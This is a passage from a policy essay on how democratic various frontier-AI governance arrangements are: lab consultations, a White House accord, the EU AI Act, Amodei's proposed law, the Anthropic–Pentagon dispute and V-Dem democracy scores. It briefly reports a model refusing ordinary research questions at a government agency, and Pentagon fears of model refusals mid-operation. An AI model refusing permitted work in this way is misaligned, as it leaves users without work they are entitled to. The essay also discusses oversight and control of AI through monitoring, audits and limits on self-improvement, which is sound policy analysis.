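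Ovadya and colleagues also grade the Community Forums at level 1, because they inform Meta's policies and products without binding the company. Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, so the grade is not just outside criticism. Because Meta made no commitment beforehand, it is hard to tell whether a forum changed a decision or agreed with what Meta would have done anyway.

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, argues that AI labs' public consultations risk becoming symbolic. It says that OpenAI kept all decision-making power and never connected its experiments to its decisions about releasing models, so the experiments look more like "market research masquerading as a public good". It also objects to the agenda, because OpenAI asked how its systems could improve democracy when it should have asked how to develop them democratically. The institute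 has an interest in finding fault with rival methods, but anyone can check that the consultations did not bind the labs.

The institute also thinks that Anthropic's participants knew too little. The public's statements included "AI should be more convenient", which gives an engineer almost no guidance. But making poorly informed conclusions binding would do more harm than good, so this complaint weakens the demand for binding power. A lab could first spend more on briefing and deliberation, then commit to the result on a narrow question. Level 1 may be a reasonable start, but it is hard to defend as a permanent arrangement for decisions that affect people who cannot opt out.

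The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the institute cites, doubts that more participation is the answer. He considers it expensive and morally short-sighted, and would rather make existing administrative and executive bodies more democratic. Ovadya and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that labs are closer to the relevant facts, can act faster than regulators, and make models that cross borders. The last point also counts against Anthropic's exercise, which consulted only Americans about a model for users in many countries.

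### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

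The one-page document sets out four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not unintentionally hack into systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor should check them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

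Under the accord, each company's audit results go to its own board, and neither the government nor the public receives them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not establish a government-appointed auditor or specify a common testing method. Each company can therefore choose who audits it and, at least until the signatories agree on standards, what the audit covers. Board members answer at most to shareholders. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

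The accord is not legally enforceable and sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it might face bad publicity, unhappy customers or an angry president. A consumer protection agency might also argue that the company had deceived the public by breaking its promise, but that case would rest on other laws, and the company could point to the accord's loose wording.

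In the accord's favour, its text is public, unlike the government's framework for testing models before release, and its signatories run many of the most important companies in the field. An outside audit, even one that reports only to a board, may find problems that the company's own staff missed. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Until a legislature does so, the accord is a promise by private companies that is weakly democratic because an elected president signed it.

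### Powers set out in statute

European Union law already lets a public authority order a frontier model off the market. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts. It can require the developer to correct any breach or reduce any serious risk it finds. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

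A lab does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model in Europe. This makes the AI Act less restrictive than a licensing system, but it also means the Commission may act only after a dangerous model has reached users. Withdrawing a model works if the lab runs it on its own servers, but not if the lab has published the weights.

The AI Act does well on most of the five questions. The Commission proposed it in 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, and the governments and the elected parliament added them during negotiations, so the executive did not fully control the agenda. A lab can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Companies that build products on a model can lodge complaints with the Commission, but an ordinary citizen who thinks the Commission has been too lenient will find it much harder to bring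 a case. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission as a whole, but needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Voters therefore have some indirect control over the regulators, but cannot easily punish them for a bad decision about a single model.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested by qualified third parties for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these risks. There would be safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

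In November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published an "early outline" of legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build their own successors, and in its full form no human takes part. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

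- Frontier companies would assess risks whenever they start training a model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Regulators could block training runs and internal use as well as releases.
- Every frontier company would have to admit the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September.
- A much more capable model could not help develop the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
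- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without equivalent progress in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no figures.

The power over internal use fills a gap in his June proposal, which covered only deployment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic currently imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models. Diario TI notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic could shorten the wait whenever it liked, which it could not do if Congress had set the period.

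Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable in court for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. Both provisions would make decisions easier to contest, because a dissatisfied state legislature or an injured person could act without waiting for the federal regulator.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video startup Argil, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This is too strong, since the June essay asks for safeguards against favouritism, but control over those officials is the least developed part of the proposal. A law could require the agency to publish its thresholds, give written reasons for each order, decide by a deadline and defend its decision before a judge. It would also have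 to specify who can fire the agency's head. If the president can do so at will, voters have clearer control over the agency through the president, but the president can also use it to reward allies. A fixed term protects the agency from such pressure but makes a bad regulator harder to remove.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the outline but asks who would audit the risk assessments and what would give them teeth. He says that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it takes more seriously. If so, a lab could meet a statutory duty on paper while making its real decisions elsewhere.

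Control of the agenda is a problem even for legislation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organization, likes Amodei's essay but says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the draft would have overridden certain state laws and restricted the government's power to block models except where they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock proposes turning the essay into a bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. This is a good test because a legislature votes on the text of a bill, not the essay that inspired it.

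By the end of November 2026, the blocking power in Amodei's outline was still a proposal. California, New York and Illinois had passed narrower transparency laws. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules were in place. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. This may change which bills get a hearing. Amodei's outline and the Act differ greatly, but both could pass the five-question test, because the test doesn't cover which policy a legislature should choose.

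### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is harder to judge because each side claimed to be protecting democratic government. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

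Talks collapsed in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The designation barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, which also affected other companies that used Claude in their Pentagon work. The government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

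Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
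| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No; it acted because contract talks failed |
| Result | Designation invalid; permanent injunction | Designation upheld and still in force |

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and favoured the government where the statute was ambiguous because national security was at stake. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting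 judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent, which nobody had found.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's model for government, once it was in use. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm warns that this reasoning could apply much more widely, for instance to a logistics company that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection.

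On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

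### When an elected executive acts alone

Voters elected the president, who chose Hegseth, and the Senate confirmed him, but nobody elected Amodei. Civilian control of the armed forces means that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and a contractor's veto would weaken that control. The Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes" also lets the other branches of government restrict what the contract permits. If Congress prohibited autonomous weapons, the contract would not permit them.

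Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms exclude battlefield management and weapons development, and asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" He described broader restrictions than the two limits that most reports of the negotiations mention, so the two sides may disagree about what Anthropic was refusing. If Michael is right, the refusal affected much of the military's ordinary work.

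The opposite argument is that an election gives a president an office with limited powers, not advance approval of everything his officials do. Voters in 2024 did not choose between policies on military chatbots, and they cannot reject one decision by Hegseth without rejecting everything else the administration does. Amodei also points out that existing civil liberties law did not anticipate what AI surveillance could do. The phrase "all lawful purposes" therefore covers uses that are lawful only because no legislator had imagined them, as well as those a legislature approved.

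American constitutional law can help us judge how democratic an executive decision is. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman after he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its will. An executive order on a matter Congress has not addressed has some democratic authority, but less than one that carries out a statute.

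Hegseth could cite a statute, FASCSA, which Congress passed in 2018. The disagreement is over whether Congress meant it to cover an American supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The majority resolves ambiguity in the government's favour, which in effect treats unclear legislation as permission, and Congress would have to pass another law to withdraw it. Someone who values democracy might prefer to resolve ambiguity against the government when the power in question can do so much damage to one of its critics.

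The Pentagon's decision not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms was easy to justify, because an elected administration may decide what equipment it wants and Congress controls the budget. The designation is harder to justify, because it used public power against the seller and restricted other companies too. Congress had told agencies to give suppliers notice and a chance to respond before excluding them. The appeals court found that the department had not followed these procedures but considered the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The court also accepted that the matter was urgent, since war with Iran broke out within days.

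Seventeen former national security officials told the court that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and supplied the reasons later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* says they had served under both parties, though the best-known signatories, such as Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, worked for Democratic presidents. A think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief on the other side. The dates support the officials' account of the order of events but do not prove that the reasons were false.

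Judged by the five questions, the designation had a limited democratic basis when Hegseth issued it. It was binding, and voters could eventually replace the administration. But one official controlled the agenda, few people took part, and Anthropic had no proper chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic's later access to the courts improved the process considerably, even though the courts disagreed.

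### When a company refuses

A company that refuses a government can protect citizens from an abuse of power. Anthropic declined to contribute its own product, which left Congress free to legislate and the Pentagon free to build autonomous weapons. OpenAI also had a $200 million Pentagon contract, so Anthropic was not the only possible supplier. The refusal brought the question of autonomous weapons and surveillance before the courts and the public, when it might otherwise have remained a clause in a confidential contract. The former officials argue that punishing such a refusal would discourage every lab from building safeguards that a defence secretary might dislike.

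A company's limits on government use of its AI can also usurp a decision that belongs to the public. Suppose every frontier lab adopted the same two limits. The Pentagon would have nowhere else to buy, and a handful of executives would have banned a type of weapon that Congress had left legal. Even people who welcome that result might object if labs refused to let a government use AI to enforce environmental law or collect taxes from the rich. The executives would have the same power in each case, and voters could not remove them.

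Three features of a refusal help distinguish the two. The first is whether the government has an alternative. The further a lab's models are ahead of its competitors', the more its refusal resembles a veto. Anthropic had competitors, but the Pentagon still used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, and the former officials warned that losing the company's Mythos model would harm cybersecurity.

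Disclosure also matters, because a commander can plan around a limit written into a contract, but a model that unexpectedly refuses during an operation can get people killed. Anthropic stated its two limits openly, but the refusals at one agency explain why the Pentagon worried about limits it did not know of. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

The last feature is whether the company accepts the decision when a legislature and the courts have settled the matter by a fair process. A company that does so can still lawfully decline a contract, but it doesn't interfere with what it has already sold or try to prevent the government from buying elsewhere. When Anthropic took its case to court, it acted like a company that accepts that someone else has the final word.

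On this evidence, Anthropic's refusal was closer to a check than a usurpation, but mainly because Congress had not decided the question and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The refusal was not democratic, because citizens did not choose Anthropic's two limits. It would be best for democracy if Congress legislated on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei has to decide for everyone.

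### The cases compared

| Case | Agenda | Participation | Binding force | Contestation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab consultations | The lab | Samples of the public; in OpenAI's grants, teams it selected | None | No appeal | None by the public |
| White House Accord | The president and the companies | Six executives and the president | Moral only | No procedure; audits go to boards | Voters can replace the president; shareholders, the boards |
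| EU AI Act | Commission, member states and parliament | Elected representatives and officials | Yes | Courts, mainly for companies | Parliament can dismiss the Commission |
| Amodei's proposed US law | Congress, under lobbying | Elected representatives; agency and licensed testers | Yes, if enacted | Liability suits and state laws; review of agency orders not yet specified | Voters, for Congress; agency unspecified |
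| Pentagon's designation | The defence secretary | A few officials | Yes | Courts, afterwards | Voters, indirectly |
| Anthropic's refusal | The company | Its managers | Only on use of its own product | The government can buy elsewhere or legislate | None by the public |

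## How to decide which states count as democratic

The five questions apply to one decision process at a time. A rule that reserves decisions for democratic governments must also define which governments qualify. Its drafters could use a score on a published index, membership of an existing club, alliance with the United States, or a list of things a government must not do with AI. These definitions admit different sets of states.

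### What each definition measures

Three indices are the most widely used. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores countries from 0 to 1. Freedom House, an American non-profit, awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a private research firm, scores countries from 0 to 10 and sorts them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes.

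| Definition | What it measures | Who controls it | How a state can game or contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive, as country experts rate them | Academics | Hold multiparty elections that the opposition cannot win; dispute the experts' judgement |
| Freedom House | Political rights and civil liberties, as analysts and advisers rate them | A non-profit that has long relied on US government grants | Pass liberal laws and ignore them; point to the funding |
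| Economist's index | Elections and liberties, plus participation, political culture and how well government functions | A private company | Raise turnout; object that the raters are anonymous |
| G7 | Acceptance by seven rich democracies | Its members, by consensus and without a charter | Court the members |
| OECD | Economic policy and, at entry, commitment to democracy | Its members, unanimously | Reform before joining and relapse afterwards |
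| Council of Europe | Human rights and the rule of law, in Europe only | Member governments, with a human rights court | Ignore the court and rely on other members' reluctance to expel |
| Alliance with the United States | Usefulness to American strategy | The president and Congress | Offer bases, investment or arms purchases |
| AI conduct standard | What a government does with AI | Whoever writes and audits the standard | Legalize the practice, hide it or give it to a contractor |

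Democracy indices are useful because no government votes on the result. But they disagree, so the choice of index can determine whether a state counts as democratic. In 2021 V-Dem reclassified India as an autocracy and Freedom House lowered it to "partly free", while the Economist's index still called it a flawed democracy. Governments also try harder to influence a ranking once it has consequences. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data on China and other countries.

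Clubs test democracy mainly when a state joins. V-Dem now classifies three of the OECD's 38 members, Hungary, Mexico and Türkiye, as autocracies. Clubs can also exclude a state for reasons unrelated to democracy. V-Dem rates Taiwan as a liberal democracy, but it belongs to none of the three clubs in the table, and most governments do not recognize it as a state. The Council of Europe admits only European states, which rules out Japan and South Korea.

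A test based on alliance with the United States would give the US government control of the list. American law lets the president name "major non-NATO allies", and those named include Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco and Qatar, which V-Dem puts in its least democratic class. Researchers also currently disagree about how democratic the United States is, so it would be odd to let its government decide which states qualify.

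Conduct standards deal with AI directly and apply to elected and unelected governments alike. OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". The definition also covers inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to disadvantage those people, retaliating against people who lawfully exercise their rights, and fabricating evidence. A parliament under the ruling party's control can authorize almost anything, so the word "unconstrained" is important, but a government could argue that even a weak warrant procedure is a constraint. The ban covers people within a government's own jurisdiction, so it does not protect foreigners abroad.

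Someone also has to check each state's conduct. In its agreement with the US defence department, OpenAI says that it runs its models through the cloud, controls their safeguards and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. That lets the company see something of how the department uses its models, but nobody has a comparable view of how an army uses an open-weight model it has downloaded. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* acknowledges that secrecy makes outside checks harder.

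Judging governments by their conduct is a reasonable way to decide which of them may buy a model. It is less suitable for deciding who should make rules for others, because a hereditary ruler who refrains from mass surveillance still has no mandate from the people he governs.

### How V-Dem builds its scores and classes

V-Dem publishes its method and data in more detail than the other indices, which makes it the easiest to write into a rule. It draws on more than 4,200 experts, 61% of whom were born or live in the main country they rate. They answer specific questions, such as whether the legislature would investigate illegal acts by the executive, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model then adjusts for strict and lenient raters and estimates how uncertain each result is.

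The Electoral Democracy Index, *E*, follows Robert Dahl's account of democracy and has five components: elected officials, clean elections, the right to vote, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the five, and the other half multiplies them together, so one very low component pulls the whole score down. The Liberal Component Index, *L*, covers checks by courts and the legislature, civil liberties and equality before the law.

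V-Dem combines the two into the Liberal Democracy Index:

*LDI = 0.25P + 0.25L + 0.5PL*

Here *P* is *E* raised to the power 1.585, which reduces middling electoral scores. An *E* of 0.5, for example, becomes a *P* of about 0.33. Because of the *PL* term, good courts cannot fully make up for bad elections. For the United States in 2025, *E* was 0.74, so *P* was about 0.62, and *L* was 0.75. The three terms are about 0.155, 0.188 and 0.233, which add up to 0.576. The published score is 0.57, and the difference comes from rounding.

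A separate scheme, Regimes of the World, sorts countries into four classes. It does not simply cut the Liberal Democracy Index at fixed points. The political scientist Anna Lührmann and colleagues set out its rules in 2018:

- A closed autocracy has no real multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature.
- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they are not free and fair enough, or *E* is 0.5 or lower.
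- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and an *E* above 0.5.
- A liberal democracy also has an *L* above 0.8 and high ratings on access to justice and on transparent, predictably enforced laws.

Because of the extra requirements, a country can score higher than another but be placed in a lower class. In the 2025 data, Canada scores 0.74 on the Liberal Democracy Index and is classed as an electoral democracy, while Italy scores 0.64 and is classed as a liberal democracy. Canada's *L* of 0.87 is high enough for a liberal democracy, so Canada presumably fell short on one of the individual ratings. A rule should therefore specify whether it uses the score or the class.

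### Ten jurisdictions under two thresholds

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives countries' scores and classes for the end of 2025. A plus or minus sign means that a country might belong in the class above or below, given the uncertainty in the data. The strict rule in this table admits only liberal democracies, while the loose rule also admits electoral democracies.

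| Jurisdiction | Electoral index | Liberal index | Class | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.86 | 0.80 | Liberal democracy (−) | In | In |
| South Korea | 0.82 | 0.74 | Liberal democracy | In | In |
| Japan | 0.82 | 0.73 | Liberal democracy | In | In |
| Taiwan | 0.80 | 0.70 | Liberal democracy | In | In |
| United Kingdom | 0.77 | 0.69 | Electoral democracy (+) | Out | In |
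| Israel | 0.69 | 0.59 | Electoral democracy (+) | Out | In |
| United States | 0.74 | 0.57 | Electoral democracy (+) | Out | In |
| India | 0.38 | 0.26 | Electoral autocracy | Out | Out |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.10 | 0.08 | Closed autocracy | Out | Out |
| China | 0.07 | 0.04 | Closed autocracy | Out | Out |

The strict rule would pose a problem for anyone who wants democracies to govern frontier AI. It admits Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips, but excludes the home countries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The governments it admits could restrict hardware supplies, but they have little direct authority over the leading labs.

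The strict list is also fragile. Uncertainty in the data alone could remove France or add the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, so the list could include anywhere from three to seven of these ten states. Other indices draw the line elsewhere. The Economist's index for 2024 rated Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom as full democracies, but France and South Korea as flawed ones. Only Japan and Taiwan would pass the strict test on both that index and V-Dem's latest.

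The loose rule is more stable because none of the ten has a plus or minus sign that would put its classification as a democracy or autocracy in doubt. Worldwide, Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies, with a plausible range from 74 to 95, so a rule open to every state would still face disputes. The loose rule's main drawback among these ten is that it excludes India, which has more people than any other country and a large share of the world's software engineers. Indian ministers have dismissed the foreign raters as self-appointed. They can also point out that Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority in 2024, which would be surprising if the elections were a formality. But V-Dem's electoral index also counts freedom of expression and association, and a government can restrict both and still do badly in elections.

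### The American downgrade

The United States had been a liberal democracy in V-Dem's data for more than 50 years. According to Nord and colleagues, its liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. That is the largest one-year fall in American data going back to 1789.

The score for checks by Congress fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61, because the experts now think Congress is unlikely to question or investigate misconduct by the executive. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The score for checks by the courts fell much less in the last year, from 0.90 to 0.84. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon fit this pattern, since one court ruled for the company and the other for the government.

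The score does not yet reflect any change in the quality of American elections, because V-Dem reassesses most election indicators only in election years. The 2025 figures still rely on the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. The next edition will cover the November 2026 midterms.

*Losing Liberal Democracy*, a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, describes the United States as slipping towards a "democratic grey zone". V-Dem uses that term for electoral democracies that might be autocracies. The United States is instead an electoral democracy close to the threshold for liberal democracy. Its liberal component score is 0.75, less than one standard deviation (0.06) below the required 0.8.

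Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators wrote a critical commentary in the same report. They call the breakpoints between classes arbitrary and object to "inflated language" and too little attention to uncertainty. They add that liberal democracy scores for 175 of 179 countries did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. However, they don't dispute the American decline, which they call "the big story". V-Dem's steering committee formally endorses only the main indices, not the four-class scheme.

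Other political scientists distrust expert ratings in general. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little global decline in democracy, and that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that such measures miss much of what modern autocrats do, such as pressuring the media. Little and Meng were writing about global trends, but their worry also applies to ratings of the United States. About three-quarters of V-Dem's experts have doctorates, and the Trump administration is in open conflict with American universities. If that conflict biases most of the raters in the same direction, V-Dem's statistical model can't correct for it the way it can for a single harsh rater.

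The evidence that American democracy has declined is good, because it includes documented events such as the dismissal of inspectors general from at least 17 agencies. The evidence that the country has fallen into a lower class of regime is weaker, and a rule that attaches serious consequences to a state's class alone would depend on it.

### When a member's score falls

Democratic backsliding is common enough that any membership rule has to provide for it. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, including the United Kingdom, the United States and seven members of the European Union. Decline can also be fast. The recent fall in the American democracy score was as large as one that took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán.

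**Automatic exclusion** is predictable and spares members from accusing one another, but it can expel states too readily. V-Dem lowered South Korea to electoral democracy after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, and a year later rated it a liberal democracy again. A strict rule would have expelled the country and then readmitted it, even though its parliament and courts had stopped the president. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed about 70% of recent episodes of autocratization, so expulsion will often punish a state that is about to recover.

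V-Dem also recalculates its scores for past years in each annual edition. A country could learn that it had already failed the test two years earlier, when it voted on rules that now bind everyone. The test should therefore specify which edition counts, require low results in two successive editions before a country fails, and leave earlier votes valid.

**A vote of the other members** allows for judgement, but allied governments protect one another. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights only after all the other members agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the union's values. For years, Poland and Hungary each promised to block sanctions against the other. The Council of Europe did not expel Russia until March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although Russia had stopped holding fair elections long before.

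**Permanent membership** for founders avoids both problems but creates a worse one, because a founder that would fail the entry test can keep its vote. An excluded state can then fairly ask why the test applies only to newcomers.

Two thresholds may work best. Electoral democracy would be the condition for membership, and a large fall in a member's score would start a public review, even if the member stayed above the line. V-Dem already has a suitable measure for the second threshold, which records an episode of autocratization when small yearly declines on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1. The United States would remain a member and would have to answer questions about Congress and the press. Other members could impose conditions, such as an independent audit of how its agencies use shared models.

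V-Dem's annual data cover each calendar year and come out the following March, so a coup in January would not affect a country's classification for 14 months. Members would therefore need an emergency power to suspend a government that cancels an election or closes its legislature, and a court or panel to review the suspension soon afterwards.

A state suspended for failing the test should lose its vote and any new benefits, but it should still have to report incidents and admit inspectors. Otherwise, a government could escape its safety obligations by becoming less democratic. Members cannot take back some benefits, such as model weights that a government has copied. They could reduce this risk by giving one another access through the cloud and delivering chips in stages.

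None of this solves the problem of a very powerful member. If the United States fell below the loose threshold, the other members would have to choose between enforcing their rule and keeping most of the leading labs inside the group. They would be tempted to delay. Requiring them to publish a decision within a fixed time would make delay harder, but it would not make smaller states willing to confront the country that supplies their AI.

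### OpenAI's eligibility test

OpenAI has to decide which governments may use its models for national security, so its principles are a working example of an eligibility rule. In an earlier statement, OpenAI looked forward to more national security work in the United States and "allied countries", a criterion based only on alliance. In a June statement published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) refers to "democratic governments" and asks for frameworks that protect human rights and human oversight.

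The principles combine the two ideas. OpenAI expects to work with the United States and to give priority to key allies and partners, but says that being an ally is not sufficient. It admits that a standard based on democracy does not "neatly" fit some of these countries. For them, OpenAI would take strategic alignment into account, but alignment "should not decide the question by itself". The company will also consider:

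- democratic governance
- individual rights and human rights
- meaningful oversight
- the strength of the country's legal and accountability frameworks
- the specific risks of the proposed use.

Passing this test only makes a government eligible. OpenAI's limits on surveillance and the use of force apply to every partner, and the company may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a government persistently departs from its principles.

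A flexible test avoids an arbitrary cut-off and can treat a request to find weaknesses in a hospital's network differently from a request to choose targets. It also accounts for democratic backsliding, which many membership rules handle badly. But it gives no weights, minimum score or example of a government that would fail. A state with poor elections and great strategic value could pass if OpenAI judged the particular use safe.

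OpenAI compares its future decisions to a common-law system in which precedents gradually clarify the rules. But common-law judges publish their reasons, and the losing side can appeal. OpenAI says that it will share its precedents "with the company" and communicate any resulting changes to the principles directly. It does not commit to publishing the decisions, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it treats similar governments alike.

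Only states that are either democratic or aligned with the United States, but not both, can show which of the two criteria OpenAI is applying. The United Arab Emirates is a close American partner that bans political parties. South Africa has a liberal democracy score of 0.63, above that of the United States, but often opposes American foreign policy. If OpenAI accepted the Emirates for a sensitive use and rejected South Africa for the same one, alignment would explain the decisions better than democracy would.

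OpenAI's commercial deals give some evidence of which states it counts as democratic, although the national security principles do not cover them. OpenAI for Countries, its programme for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments, offered help to those that wanted to build on "democratic rails". The programme's first announced project, in May 2025, was a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy. OpenAI says that it works on these partnerships with the American officials responsible for export controls, and that partner countries commit to investing in Stargate, its data-centre project in the United States. Both conditions concern American interests, and neither requires the partner country to be a democracy.

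The company could reply that renting out computing power is different from helping a security service, and that the Emirates might otherwise buy from China. The second point is a serious strategic argument. The principles rely on a similar one, that the balance of power could shift against democracy if authoritarian states have advanced AI while the United States and its allies do not. But this argument concerns which bloc should be stronger, and an autocracy can help the democratic bloc without giving its own people any say over how it uses AI.

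The principles also give the United States a status that a low democracy score could not easily remove. OpenAI describes the country as its home jurisdiction, whose laws hold the company accountable. This is true and would remain true if American elections deteriorated. OpenAI could in theory reassess the government's eligibility, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows the possible consequences of a refusal.

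A similar rule should state the security and democracy tests separately. The security test would assess whether a government is likely to leak a model, pass it to a hostile state or use it against other members. The democracy test would assess whether the people a government rules can control how it uses AI. Access to chips and model weights may require passing both. A vote on common rules should depend on the democracy test, because a government that votes on them claims authority over other people, and being a useful ally does not give it that authority.

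### China's claim to be a democracy

China's government disputes that a democratic standard would exclude it. In December 2021, days before an American summit for democracies, the State Council Information Office published a white paper titled *China: Democracy That Works*. The white paper calls the country a "whole-process people's democracy" and argues that a country is not truly democratic if its people wake up to vote and then go dormant until the next election. It says democracy should cover the whole process of government, which it divides into elections, consultation, decision-making, management and oversight.

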